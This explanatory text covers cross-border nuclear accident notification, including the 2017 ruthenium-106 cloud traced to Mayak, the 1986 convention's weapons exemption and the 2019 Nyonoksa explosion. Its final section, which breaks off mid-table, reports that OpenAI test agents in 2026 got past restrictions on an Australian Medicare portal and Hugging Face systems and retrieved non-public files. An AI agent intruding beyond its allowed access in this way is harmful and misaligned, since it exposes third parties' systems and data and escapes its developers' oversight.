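In October 2014 two associations of European regulators, HERCA for radiation protection and WENRA for nuclear safety, agreed on a way to reduce such differences in the first hours of an accident. Under their approach, neighbouring countries at first follow the protective measures of the country where the accident happened, unless they have a strong reason to disagree.

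Suppose a reactor stands 10 kilometres from a border and its government tells everyone within 20 kilometres to stay indoors. The neighbouring country gives the same instruction in its part of that area. Villages on both sides of the border then get the same advice, and each government can improve its own assessment afterwards.

If the accident state acts late, however, neighbours that wait for it will be late too. The approach therefore includes a simplified scheme for a severe accident in which, in WENRA's words, "little or no confirmed information is available". Under this scheme, countries should be ready to evacuate people within 5 kilometres of a plant, and to use sheltering and iodine tablets within 20 kilometres. They should also have a strategy for extending evacuation to 20 kilometres, and sheltering and iodine tablets to 100 kilometres.

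The *HERCA-WENRA Approach for a better cross-border coordination of protective actions* (2014) describes the arrangement as voluntary. National authorities keep the final decision. In Austria, for example, the federal environment and health ministries decide, according to HERCA's *Emergency preparedness and response country fact sheet, Austria* (2024). The approach covers only the early phase of an accident, so it would not have settled the years-long disputes over food imports.

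No reactor accident in Europe has tested the approach. Regulators had tested an earlier version in practice by June 2014 (HERCA, 2014), but attempts to apply the final version showed that countries could interpret it differently. HERCA (2019) issued a glossary to clarify the parts that countries "are, or may be" interpreting differently. Regulators can settle such questions in advance, but they face much less pressure in an exercise than in a real accident, when a minister may have to explain why people across the border are leaving and those at home are not.

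## The ruthenium-106 cloud of 2017 and independent radiation monitoring

In the autumn of 2017 a cloud of ruthenium-106 spread over most of Europe at harmless levels. Countries that detected it had to work out from their own measurements what had escaped and from where, as Sweden did after the alarm at Forsmark in 1986. Unlike in 1986, no government has ever reported an accident that could have caused the release.

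Ruthenium-106 forms when uranium or plutonium atoms split, and it loses half its activity in just over a year. De Meutter, Camps and colleagues write in *Source Localization of Ruthenium-106 Detections in Autumn 2017 Using Inverse Modelling* that it has no natural sources and no measurable background in the air. Any detection therefore means that someone released it.

### The first detections

On Monday 2 October 2017 a laboratory in Italy told colleagues in other countries that it had found ruthenium-106 in the air of Milan. Many European laboratories pump air through a filter for a week, then put the filter in a detector that identifies radionuclides by the energy of their gamma rays. They usually change filters on Mondays, so others soon had results too. Later that day the Czech Republic, Austria and Norway reported between 1 and 10 millibecquerels per cubic metre. Two days later the Swiss,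 Austrian and Norwegian authorities were publishing notices.

*Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019) compiles more than 1,120 measurements of ruthenium in the air and about 200 of ruthenium on the ground or in rain, from some 330 places. The highest air reading was 176 millibecquerels per cubic metre, at Zimnicea in southern Romania on 30 September 2017. An adult breathing that air for a day would inhale about 4 becquerels and receive at most 0.0003 millisieverts, roughly the dose that natural sources deliver in an hour.

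Romania's readings stood out partly because its stations changed filters several times a day. Suppose a cloud with 140 millibecquerels per cubic metre takes a full day to pass over two stations. A station with a daily filter reports 140, but one with a weekly filter also collects six days of clean air and reports 20. When Masson and colleagues corrected for this, the Romanian values were no longer the highest and fell in the same range as those from the Urals to southern central Europe.

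The weekly routine also delayed the warning. Stations in eastern Romania had stopped detecting ruthenium the day before the Italian laboratory sent its message. The delay did no harm in 2017. Automatic dose-rate stations would have registered a dangerous cloud sooner, but a country relying on weekly filters alone might have learned of it only after it had passed.

### Tracing the cloud to the southern Urals

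The Romanian filters recorded the cloud's movement in unusual detail, from its arrival in the east of the country on 29 September to its spread westward. Three-quarters of the stations that detected it did so on only one or two days, which suggests that the release lasted less than a day. The cloud was about 600 kilometres wide by then, so it must have come a long way, which is strong evidence against a source in Romania.

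Masson and colleagues then used recorded winds to calculate the path of the air that reached Zimnicea. Some of it had passed close to the Mayak nuclear complex in the southern Urals between the evening of 25 September and noon on 26 September. Mayak belongs to Rosatom and reprocesses spent reactor fuel, dissolving it to recover uranium and plutonium. In 1957 a waste tank exploded there and contaminated a strip more than 100 kilometres long.

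A wind path shows where the air has been but not how much material entered it. To estimate the amount, researchers run a dispersion model, which calculates how wind and rain would spread a release from each possible site to each station. If a site releases twice as much, the model predicts twice the reading everywhere, so they can write the problem as a set of linear equations:

y = Mq + error

Here y is the list of readings and q the list of unknown releases. Each number in M is the reading that one unit released at a particular site would produce at a particular station. The error covers mistakes in the weather data, the model and the measurements. Researchers know y, calculate M, and look for the q that best reproduces the readings.

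Suppose there are two possible sites, A in the east and B in the west, and three stations. The model gives the reading at each station, in millibecquerels per cubic metre, for every terabecquerel released (a terabecquerel is a million million becquerels):

| Station | Per terabecquerel from A | Per terabecquerel from B | Actual reading | Predicted: 202 from A | Predicted: 68 from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
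| 1 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 41 | 40.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 19 | 20.2 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 5 | 4.0 | 13.6 |

The last two columns use the release from each site that minimizes the sum of the squared errors. For site A this is 202 terabecquerels, and the predictions come close to all three readings. The best-fitting release from site B predicts almost nothing at station 1, which recorded the most. If the calculation allows releases from both sites, it assigns 202 terabecquerels to A and 0.2 to B.

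The method works here because the two sites would produce different patterns. If a site C were close to A, and the model gave 0.19, 0.095 and 0.019 for the same three stations, a release of about 213 terabecquerels from C would fit the readings exactly as well as 202 from A. Investigators could then use the readings to identify the region but not the plant.

### How firm the estimates are

In *Robustness of a reconstructed source term to meteorological data and deposition scheme*, Saunier, Quélo and colleagues (2020) applied this method to 336 possible locations between eastern Europe and the Urals. For each location, they estimated the best-fitting release on each day, then counted the readings that the model reproduced to within a factor of two. In the toy example, site A would score three out of three and site B one.

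Locations in the southern Urals scored above 40 per cent. That is far from a perfect match, but a dispersion model must predict both the cloud's path over thousands of kilometres and its concentration at each station. A wide area from the northern Urals to western Russia scored between 30 and 40 per cent, so the scores favour the southern Urals but do not rule out other places. To identify Mayak, researchers needed both the readings and a map of nuclear plants, which showed that it was the only one in the best-scoring area.

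The amount of ruthenium-106 released is less certain than the region it came from. Saunier and colleagues estimated totals between 115 and 581 terabecquerels for a release at Mayak, depending on the weather data, the treatment of fallout and how they measured errors. When they minimised the squared errors, the few high readings dominated the fit. Comparing the logarithms of the readings and predictions instead gave low readings more weight and produced totals about a third as large on average.

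*Atmospheric modeling and source reconstruction of radioactive ruthenium* (2019) had earlier estimated that about 250 terabecquerels were released, mostly on 26 September. Masson and colleagues use the same figure. That is far more than the 0.52 terabecquerels of ruthenium-106 that escaped in a 1993 explosion at Tomsk-7, another Russian reprocessing plant.

*Source reconstruction via deposition measurements of an undeclared radiological atmospheric release* (Van Leuven, De Meutter and colleagues, 2025) lists seven earlier reconstructions, whose estimates of the total release range from some hundreds of terabecquerels to about 1,000. Most place the release in the southern Urals, between 24 and 26 September. The seven studies draw heavily on the same air measurements, so they do not independently confirm one another. Van Leuven and colleagues instead used 30 measurements of rain and fallout,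 all taken more than 1,000 kilometres from Mayak, and found that these could also locate the source, though less precisely than air readings would.

### Evidence for a reprocessing plant

The filters also helped to identify the kind of accident. A damaged reactor releases many radionuclides, but these filters contained ruthenium and hardly anything else unusual. Eye clinics treat tumours with small ruthenium-106 sources, usually of less than 10 million becquerels each. A release of 250 terabecquerels would have required at least 25 million of them.

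Masson and colleagues reject another possible source, a satellite burning up, because mountain stations recorded less ruthenium than nearby stations lower down, whereas material falling from space should have been more concentrated at altitude. Space organisations also knew of no missing satellite, and ruthenium-106 would be an unlikely power source because it decays too quickly for most missions.

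A few very sensitive stations detected traces of ruthenium-103, which loses half its activity in 39 days. The ratio of ruthenium-103 to ruthenium-106 halves about every 44 days after fuel leaves a reactor. The measured ratio was about 0.00027. Falling to that level from a starting ratio of 2 would take almost 13 halvings, or about 565 days. Masson and colleagues calculated 530 to 590 days for ordinary power reactor fuel. Fuel of that age is unusually fresh for reprocessing, since plants usually wait three years or more for its radioactivity to fall.

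An order from an Italian physics laboratory may have given Mayak a reason to hurry. The laboratory wanted a compact source of cerium-144, which decays quickly and so is easier to make from spent fuel that has recently left the reactor. When a plant dissolves spent fuel in nitric acid, some of the ruthenium turns into a volatile gas that the plant has to capture. A failure at this stage could release ruthenium with little other radioactive material. Mayak cancelled the order shortly after the cloud appeared. The timing suggests a link, but nobody outside Russia has seen plant records that connect the order with a release.

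Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, tested whether the fuel had a military purpose. They measured the stable forms of ruthenium on a Vienna air filter used during the episode and on four filters from other dates between 2015 and 2018. The comparison filters contained natural ruthenium, but the filter from the episode had much less of the lighter forms and more of the heavier ones.

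This difference is useful because splitting plutonium produces a heavier mixture of ruthenium than splitting uranium-235. Fuel for making weapons plutonium spends little time in a reactor, so most of its ruthenium comes from uranium-235. Power reactor fuel stays in longer, builds up plutonium and gets much of its energy from splitting it. The ruthenium on the Vienna filter matched that of used fuel from a VVER, a Russian power reactor design, mixed with some natural ruthenium.

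Mayak routinely reprocesses fuel from one type of VVER. The finding therefore fits the Mayak hypothesis and makes a weapons origin unlikely, but it rests on one filter from the episode. Many countries run VVERs, so the match cannot identify the plant without the wind evidence and the short list of reprocessing plants.

### Russia's replies and the IAEA's survey

On 7 October 2017 the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre asked the agency's 43 European member states for ruthenium-106 measurements and information about any known source, according to *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release*. All the states sent data, although the drafters of the Early Notification Convention had dropped a duty to share measurements. None reported an accident or a known source, and the agency had no power to check these answers.

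The Russian replies came from several bodies:

| Date | Reply |
|---|---|
| 9 October 2017 | The authorities of Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk, two regions in the Urals, rule out a release there |
| 21 November | Roshydromet, the state weather and environment service, says it measured ruthenium-106 in the southern Urals in late September; Mayak denies being the source |
| 8 December | Russian officials say that the soil around Mayak contains no trace of ruthenium and suggest a satellite |
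| 31 January and 11 April 2018 | An international commission, convened by a Russian institute, meets twice |

Rosatom said there had been no incidents at any of its sites in September or October, and Russia referred the IAEA to this statement. Roshydromet's announcement did not directly contradict it, since a cloud can pass over a region without starting there. But the readings were hard to reconcile with a suggested Romanian source, because the air had been moving from the Urals towards Romania.

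The deputy director of the Nuclear Safety Institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences argued that a release at Mayak would have left enormous concentrations of ruthenium in the local soil. Masson and colleagues also thought the known deposits were lower than one might expect near a major release. But they pointed out that few people had sampled the soil and that scientists have a poor understanding of how ruthenium gas settles.

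The claim that there was no ruthenium at all is much weaker. Russia's own monitoring bulletins recorded up to 343 becquerels per square metre within 20 kilometres of Mayak. In December 2017 CRIIRAD, an independent French laboratory, tested soil at eight places outside the restricted zone, all at least about 16 kilometres from the plant. One sample, from west-south-west of the plant, roughly the direction the cloud had taken, contained the equivalent of 580 to 1,200 becquerels per square metre. This one sample out of eight does not prove where the cloud started.

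The same institute set up the international commission, with experts from Russia, Germany, France, Finland, Sweden and the United Kingdom. According to Hopp and colleagues, its members agreed that about 100 terabecquerels had escaped. An official from Russia's nuclear regulator told them that he had inspected Mayak in November and found no sign that anything abnormal had happened there in October. The commission decided it had too little data to confirm any explanation. Russian experts could thus agree with foreign colleagues that a large release had occurred without agreeing that it came from Mayak.

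Measurements from abroad have established that a release happened, roughly how large it was and which region it probably came from. More of them would be unlikely to show which building it came from, what failed or whether the managers knew. For that, investigators would need the plant's filters, stack readings and work records, or a witness, and the convention gives foreign investigators no right to any of these. In 2025 Van Leuven and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet officially declared a release.

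### Whether silence breached Article 1

If the ruthenium came from Mayak, the release met most of the conditions in Article 1 of the Early Notification Convention. Reprocessing plants are on the Convention's list of facilities, and the material crossed borders. An escape of this size during reprocessing would almost certainly count as an accident. It is less clear whether the release met the last condition, that it "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

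The doses in Europe were far too small to meet it. Kazakhstan is a harder case, because its border is only about 200 kilometres from Mayak. Suppose the wind had carried all 250 terabecquerels towards the border over one day, at 5 metres per second, in a cloud 40 kilometres wide and 500 metres deep. The air at the border would have contained about 29 becquerels per cubic metre. Someone breathing it all day would have received about 0.04 millisieverts, or roughly a week's natural radiation. A government could reasonably have called even this dose insignificant, although a narrower cloud or heavy rain could have increased people's exposure.

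A better argument for a breach is that "could be" depends on what a government knows when it has to decide whether to notify. If Mayak's managers knew that ruthenium was escaping but not how much, they could not have been sure that doses abroad would be small, and the duty to notify may have existed for some hours until they could be sure. But to prove a breach this way, another government would have to show what the managers knew on 25 or 26 September, and the filters contain no evidence of that.

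On the available evidence, Russia probably did not breach Article 1, even if Mayak was the source. This conclusion reflects the article's threshold more than Russia's openness. The release led to official notices in several countries and an IAEA survey of 43 states, yet the treaty probably did not require anyone to explain it. The IAEA's non-binding safety standards also cover events of "perceived" significance abroad, so they would have given Russia a clear reason to report.

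### Three networks that can check a government's account

The message from Italy went through the Ring of Five, an informal group of laboratories founded in the mid-1980s by Sweden, West Germany, Finland, Norway and Denmark. It now includes laboratories in 22 countries. Members exchange results directly, without waiting for their governments to agree on a statement. In January 2017 the group had circulated a similar alert about iodine-131.

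The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs a worldwide network for detecting nuclear explosions. Governments adopted the treaty in 1996, but it has not entered into force. The network also detects accidents, since its filters collect radioactive particles whatever their origin. In 2017 its stations found traces of ruthenium-106 as far away as Florida, Guadeloupe, Kuwait and Mongolia.

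Safecast is a volunteer project that began in Japan soon after the Fukushima accident. Its members build or buy Geiger counters, many with GPS, and publish the readings on an open map.

| | Ring of Five | CTBTO | Safecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Laboratories in 22 countries | Almost 80 radionuclide stations worldwide | More than 100 million readings, many of them in Japan |
| Sensitivity | Typically 0.1 to 10 microbecquerels per cubic metre | Tens of microbecquerels per cubic metre or less, from daily filters | Total radiation only, without identifying radionuclides |
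| Access to data | Shared among members, who may publish their own | Open to treaty members; researchers must sign a confidentiality agreement | Open to everyone |
| Owner | The participating laboratories, many of them public bodies | Member states, through the CTBTO and host institutions | Volunteers and a non-profit organisation |

A microbecquerel is a millionth of a becquerel, so the highest reading of 2017 was at least 17,000 times what a typical Ring of Five laboratory can detect. The group's main weakness is that most of its members are in Europe, so a release that blew east from the Urals might have reached few of them. A government could also tell a public laboratory to keep quiet, though it could not silence laboratories in 21 other countries.

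The CTBTO's stations cover far more of the world, but with large gaps between them. Its confidentiality rules allowed Masson and colleagues to consult its results but not to publish its raw data, so other researchers cannot check that part of the evidence without an agreement of their own. A host country may also be able to interrupt the data, and several Russian stations stopped transmitting in August 2019.

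Anyone can download Safecast's readings, and no government controls them. But a Geiger counter could not have detected the 2017 cloud. Even at Zimnicea, the ruthenium in the air would have raised the outdoor dose rate by less than a ten-thousandth of its normal level. Europe's EURDEP dose-rate stations have the same limitation. Citizen measurements are most useful after a larger accident, when residents want to know whether an official map is accurate for their street.

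### The Baltic detections of 2020

In June 2020, monitoring stations in Sweden, Finland and Norway detected several radionuclides at once, including caesium-134, caesium-137 and ruthenium-103. The readings were thousands of times lower than the 2017 peak. The caesium-134 pointed to a reactor, as it had in 1986, and the ruthenium-103, which decays within months, suggested that the fuel had been used recently. The Dutch public health institute thought a damaged fuel element in a nuclear power plant was a possible cause.

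The CTBTO was unusually open this time. Within days its head, Lassina Zerbo, published the Stockholm station's findings on Twitter, with a map of the area the material might have come from, which included parts of Scandinavia, the Baltic states and western Russia. He added that identifying the exact source was outside the organisation's mandate.

The Dutch institute had first said the material came from the direction of western Russia. After some news reports turned this into a claim that a Russian plant was responsible, the institute explained that it could not name a country. The operator of Russia's nuclear power plants said its two plants in the north-west, Leningrad and Kola, were working normally. The IAEA again asked European governments whether they knew of a cause, and again none reported one.

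## Military accidents, Article 3 and the Nyonoksa explosion of 2019

The Soviet Union built Mayak, the likely source of the 2017 ruthenium cloud, to make plutonium for weapons. Article 1 of the Early Notification Convention nevertheless covers Mayak's reprocessing plant, but not nuclear weapons. Notification of weapons accidents is voluntary under Article 3, the last-day compromise of 1986.

### Iran's proposal and the American instructions

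Iran's expert wanted the convention to cover any nuclear incident, "including nuclear weapons or nuclear weapon tests". He told the final session that two countries had opposed this. He then joined Argentina, France, Greece, India, Japan and Spain in proposing that the convention cover every nuclear accident or radiological emergency, without mentioning weapons. The same two countries objected because this wording would still have included weapons.

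The United States was plainly one of the two countries that Iran's expert left unnamed, as its own expert said he had been instructed until the day before to oppose any inclusion of weapon activities, "whether implicit or explicit". Britain was probably the other, because its expert said the voluntary Article 3 matched the position she had often outlined. China and France favoured covering all accidents.

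The American expert gave two reasons, according to the IAEA's summary record. One was national security, and the other was that weapons accidents and the hazards of weapons testing were not dangerous enough to the public to need detailed treaty duties. India's expert replied that if weapons were so safe, the nuclear-weapon states would have almost nothing to report and so no reason to object. He added that other countries wanted only an immediate warning, which would not endanger anyone's security.

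Two earlier accidents gave some support to India's position. In January 1966 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs broke up over Palomares in Spain, and two of the bombs scattered plutonium over farmland. Two years later another such bomber crashed near Thule in Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, and contaminated the sea ice. Neither accident spread material across a continent as Chernobyl did, but both contaminated another country's territory, which the American argument about small hazards did not cover.

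### How the experts reached Article 3

Mexico and Spain each made a further proposal to narrow the gap. On 13 August Mexico suggested that states agree not to act against the convention's purposes when they had an accident outside Article 1. This would have created a general duty without mentioning weapons. The next day Spain proposed covering listed accidents and any others that a state chose to report. Spain had repeatedly said it would not join the convention if its wishes were ignored.

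On the morning of 15 August several experts, including Iran's, asked the chairman, van Gorkom, to try once more. He consulted the nuclear-weapon states and returned with the sentence that became Article 3, which says that parties "may notify" in the event of accidents other than those in Article 1, to minimise radiological consequences. The American expert called his government's acceptance a major concession. Iran's expert, who had earlier said he would block agreement, let the text pass.

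The experts understood their compromise differently. Japan's expert hoped states would treat Article 3 as a genuine legal obligation, and Iraq's said it ensured that all nuclear accidents would be notified. Luxembourg's expert regretted that it imposed no obligation, and only this reading fits the word "may" in the article. India's expert thought the draft had "congenital defects" because it would let some countries do as they wanted while the rest followed new rules.

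### What the nuclear-weapon states promised

Van Gorkom appealed to the five nuclear-weapon states to confirm their intentions at the September conference. According to the Los Angeles Times, all five pledged there to disclose any weapon accident that seemed likely to affect a neighbouring country. The table compares what the five states' experts said in August with the states' later written declarations.

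| State | Position on 15 August 1986 | Written declaration on Article 3 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Would voluntarily report all accidents with actual or possible effects across a border | None in the IAEA's list to the end of 1996 |
| Soviet Union | Prepared to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and nuclear explosions, if they could have significant effects abroad | None in the list |
| United Kingdom | Intended to report accidents with nuclear weapons | Made on signing in 1986 and repeated on ratifying in 1990 |
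| China | Prepared to report accidents caused by nuclear weapons | Diplomatic note of 24 November 1986 |
| France | Wanted all accidents covered, but claimed a right to withhold information that endangered its security | None in the list |

The list in the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and Convention on Assistance* (1997) leaves out the Chinese note, which the IAEA circulated separately in December 1986. Other governments may have sent similar letters that are also missing from the list.

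The British declaration is the more specific of the two. Britain "would in practice notify" the IAEA and the affected states of accidents to "military facilities or equipment" that are outside Article 1 but have, or might have, the consequences described there. In its note, China (1986) promises to give notice "on a voluntary basis" of other accidents that might have radiological effects across a border.

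Neither declaration was negotiated with other states, as the convention was, but a government can bind itself by a public promise. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France's statements about ending its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific were legally binding, because France had made them publicly and intended to be bound. The words "voluntary" and "in practice" suggest that China and Britain did not intend to be bound. If either government later kept quiet about a weapon accident, it would embarrass itself, but another state would struggle to prove that the silence broke the law.

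Some countries nevertheless relied on the promises. India called them a "solemn assurance" when it signed the convention, and said it gave public declarations of state policy the same validity as other international commitments. Egypt and Sri Lanka declared that they read Article 1 in light of the five governments' statements. Mauritius, by contrast, formally regretted that the convention did not cover emergencies involving nuclear weapons.

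The Soviet government also overstated what had been agreed. In a message to the IAEA's regular conference later in 1986, which the agency circulated, it welcomed the recognition of "the need to notify all cases of nuclear accidents", including those involving weapons and tests, although the convention does not require this.

### Why military reactors are not exempt

The convention's notification duty covers military reactors as well as civil ones, though people sometimes describe reporting of military accidents as voluntary. Article 1 lists "any nuclear reactor wherever located" and any nuclear fuel cycle facility, without mentioning their ownership or purpose. This wording includes submarine reactors and plants that make plutonium for bombs.

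Lawyers interpret a treaty first by the ordinary meaning of its words in their context, and can then check the result against the negotiating record. Here the record supports the plain reading. The American expert said there had been wide support for covering reactors and fuel facilities "irrespective of their location or of the use to which they were put". The Austrian expert said that the text covered all military facilities and activities except weapons and weapon tests. The Australian expert said that a binding multilateral duty covering both civil and military facilities was unique.

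The British declaration also suggests that Article 1 covers some military equipment. It deals with military equipment "not of the type specified" in that article, which would be odd wording if no military equipment were of that type. India's statement on ratifying in 1988 is harder to reconcile with this reading. India complained that the convention should have covered nuclear accidents in any vessel, aircraft or spacecraft, peaceful or military. It may have doubted that naval reactors were included, although its expert had said in 1986 that the text covered "non-peaceful reactors".

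The convention therefore lets states choose whether to report accidents involving weapons, weapon tests and some other military uses of radioactive material. Article 1 covers radioisotopes only if they are used for agriculture, industry, medicine or related research, or to generate power in space, so it probably excludes military radioisotope power sources on the ground or at sea.

### The fire on the Losharik

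A reactor's inclusion on the list does not by itself create a duty to notify. On 1 July 2019 a fire killed 14 Russian naval officers aboard a nuclear-powered deep-diving submarine, usually called the Losharik, in the Barents Sea. The Russian Defence Ministry announced the deaths the next day but did not at first say that the vessel had a reactor. On 4 July the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, told President Putin that the crew had isolated the reactor and that it was in working order.

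Norway's radiation authority said Russian officials had told it of a gas explosion on board. The Russian Defence Ministry denied that there had been an explosion and that Russian officials had told Norway of one. Norway measured no abnormal radiation, and there is no public record of a formal notification under the convention.

If Shoigu's account was accurate, Russia did not have to send a notification. The reactor was on the list, but no radioactive material had escaped or was likely to. The duty would have arisen during the fire if the crew had feared losing control of the reactor and a release could have mattered abroad. Only the crew and the navy could know whether the crew had feared this. The Kremlin kept the details of the vessel secret, so Norway could check the sea and air but not the condition of the reactor.

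### The explosion at Nyonoksa

Five weeks later, on 8 August 2019, an explosion killed several people at a navy missile range near the village of Nyonoksa, on the White Sea coast. Severodvinsk, a shipbuilding city of about 180,000 people, is about 30 kilometres to the east. Russian authorities gave different accounts of the explosion over the next three weeks.

| Date | Russian body | Statement |
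|---|---|---|
| 8 August | Defence Ministry | A liquid-fuel engine exploded, killing two people and injuring six; radiation is normal |
| 8 August | Severodvinsk city administration | Radiation rose briefly around noon; the city later removes this notice from its website |
| 10 August | Rosatom | Five of its staff died and three were injured while working on an "isotope power source" for a liquid-fuel engine |
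| 13 August | Roshydromet | Dose rates in Severodvinsk rose to between 4 and 16 times the normal level |
| 26 August | Roshydromet | Samples from Severodvinsk contained four short-lived radionuclides |

The five Rosatom employees who died worked at the nuclear weapons institute in Sarov. Seven people died in total if the two deaths that the Defence Ministry announced were not among these five. Rosatom said the explosion had happened on a platform at sea and had thrown some of its staff into the water.

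Six of the automatic stations recorded a rise in radiation. The highest reading was 1.78 microsieverts an hour, compared with a normal level of about 0.11 (a microsievert is a thousandth of a millisievert). Levels returned to normal within about two and a half hours. The Defence Ministry's statement that radiation was normal was therefore false for Severodvinsk at midday, though it may have been true by the time many people read it.

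The contradictions mattered most to people nearby. Residents of Severodvinsk and Arkhangelsk bought iodine from pharmacies without knowing whether they needed it. Staff at an Arkhangelsk hospital said nobody had warned them that some of the injured men were contaminated. The regional government later confirmed that one doctor had caesium-137 in his body, but suggested it had come from food. Officials told Nyonoksa villagers to leave for some hours on 14 August, then cancelled the instruction.

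### Four radionuclides that pointed to a reactor

Roshydromet identified strontium-91, barium-139, barium-140 and lanthanum-140, which are hard to reconcile with an ordinary isotope power source. Such a source generates electricity from the heat of slowly decaying material, usually plutonium-238 or strontium-90. Very little fission occurs in it, so it should contain almost no barium-139.

Barium-139 loses half its activity every 83 minutes, so less than a hundred-thousandth is left after a day. Atoms must therefore have been splitting on the day of the explosion or very shortly before it. Material left over from a reactor test months earlier could not explain the result.

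Roshydromet attributed the rise in radiation to a cloud of radioactive gases. All four radionuclides fit this explanation because they can form from short-lived krypton or xenon. Barium-139, for example, comes from xenon-139, which has a half-life of about 40 seconds and decays first into caesium. If the barium reached the city this way, the gas must have escaped within minutes of the fission that produced it.

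A statement from Sarov also supports the view that the device was a reactor. In a television interview after the accident, Vyacheslav Solovyov, the institute's scientific director, said the institute was working on small energy sources that used radioactive materials, including fissile ones, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Rosatom's phrase "isotope power source" may have been a loose or deliberately vague name for a reactor.

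### The American account

American officials linked the accident to the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that Putin had announced in March 2018. In October 2019 Thomas DiNanno of the US State Department told a committee of the United Nations General Assembly that the missile had lain on the bed of the White Sea since a failed test in early 2018. He said that a nuclear reaction had occurred while the Russians were recovering it, causing the explosion.

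The United States' account is physically plausible, because seawater or a change in the position of the fuel could restart a reaction in a damaged reactor. That reaction would also explain the fresh barium. Russia closed part of the bay to shipping for a month, and ship-tracking data placed a vessel that carries nuclear fuel and waste in the area at about that time. But the United States did not publish the intelligence behind its account, and the four radionuclides would also fit a new test of a reactor. They are much better evidence that a reactor was involved than that it was being lifted from the seabed.

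### The silent CTBTO stations

The CTBTO detected the event with three seismic stations and one that records very low-frequency sound. Its radionuclide stations might have shown what radioactive material had escaped, but four of those in Russia stopped sending data: Dubna and Kirov on 10 August, and Bilibino and Zalesovo on 13 August. The operators reported communication and network problems.

Zerbo, the head of the organisation, published a simulation in which a plume from Nyonoksa could have reached the Dubna and Kirov stations at about the time they stopped sending data. On 20 August he said that two Russian stations were working again and sending the missing data.

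Four failures within a few days make an unrelated technical fault hard to believe, but they do not prove that anyone gave an order. Bilibino is in the far north-east, more than 4,500 kilometres from the explosion, so the loss of its data would have done little to hide a small release in the first days. If the interruptions were deliberate, the motive may have been to protect the design of a weapon, because even harmless traces on a filter can reveal what fuel a reactor used, as the ruthenium did in 2017.

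Monitoring stations outside Russia kept working. Norway's radiation authority found a tiny amount of radioactive iodine on an air filter used near the Russian border from 9 to 12 August. It could not tell whether the iodine came from Nyonoksa, because its stations detect similar traces several times a year.

### Russia's position

Russia's Defence Ministry maintained that no harmful substances had escaped. On 19 August, during a visit to France, Putin said that there was no threat and that experts were monitoring the situation. Two days later, in Finland, he said that the work concerned promising weapon systems and that military activities involved some restrictions on information.

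Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said the accident had nothing to do with the CTBTO's work and that sending it data from Russian stations was voluntary. This was a reasonable legal argument, because the test-ban treaty is not in force and the accident was not a weapon test. But it did not explain why the station operators had reported technical faults instead of a decision to withhold data.

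Russian officials also defended the weapon. Alexei Karpov, a Russian diplomat in Vienna, said the accident was linked to weapons that Russia had begun developing after the United States left a treaty limiting missile defences. That November, Putin gave awards to the dead men's families and said the men had been working on an unequalled weapon that Russia would go on perfecting. He did not describe the weapon. None of these statements cited Article 1 or Article 3, and Russia is not publicly known to have notified the IAEA of the accident under either.

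### Whether Article 1 or Article 3 applied

The convention's application depends on which account of the device is correct:

| Account | Device | Result under the convention |
|---|---|---|
| First Defence Ministry statement | Liquid-fuel engine with no nuclear material | Neither article applies |
| Rosatom | Isotope power source for a military engine | Probably Article 3, so notification is voluntary |
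| United States | Reactor in a cruise missile | Article 1, if the release meets its other conditions |

The radiation readings rule out the first account. Under Rosatom's version, Russia could argue that the source was not on the Article 1 list because it was neither civil nor in space. Another government might answer that testing a new source was scientific research, but the list refers to research "related" to agriculture, industry and medicine, which does not describe work on a weapon well.

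On the American version, however, Article 1 would cover the missile's engine as it would a submarine's, because it applies to a reactor "wherever" it is. Russia could reply that the experts had meant to leave weapons out, but they did so by not listing weapons, and they did not exclude reactors that propel them. The case is less certain than for a submarine, because nobody in 1986 seems to have discussed a nuclear-powered missile, and the American expert had wanted to keep out all "activities associated with nuclear weapons".

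Even if Article 1 covered the engine, the release had to be one that could matter for safety in another state. Suppose that someone in Severodvinsk stood outdoors at the peak dose rate for the whole two and a half hours. The extra dose from outside the body would have been:

(1.78 − 0.11) × 2.5 ≈ 4.2 microsieverts

This dose is less than an average person receives from natural sources in a day. It excludes any material the person breathed in, but the nearest foreign border, Finland's, is about 400 kilometres from Nyonoksa. The cloud would have become much more dilute over that distance, and its shortest-lived radionuclides would have decayed. Neither Norway nor Finland reported dangerous radiation levels.

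As with the ruthenium release, Russia could have had a duty to notify if its officials had feared something worse. That duty would probably have lasted no more than an hour or two, until radiation readings in Severodvinsk began to fall.

Russia therefore probably did not breach the convention on any of the three accounts. The political promises of 1986 would not have changed this, because they too covered only accidents that could affect other countries. Austria, Italy and Switzerland had proposed a trigger based on emergency measures at home, but it might not have applied either, because officials called off the villagers' evacuation, the clearest such measure, before it began.

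## AI agents in other countries' systems, 2026

States have no equivalent of the Early Notification Convention for AI accidents. In June and July 2026, agents built by OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, broke into an Australian government website and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for users around the world. OpenAI was testing the agents and had not intended either intrusion.

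### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance programme, Medicare, publishes statistics through an online portal. In June OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test of the agent's abilities. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released in parliament on 23 November, to reconstruct what happened next.

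The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got past the restrictions on the Medicare portal, retrieved public and non-public files, and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or deleted anything. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* lists the Institute and two state agencies, in New South Wales and Victoria, as other bodies whose systems may have been affected.

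The intrusion took place before dawn on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The table uses Australian time.

| Australian time | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 04:00 to 05:00 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the intrusion | 54 |
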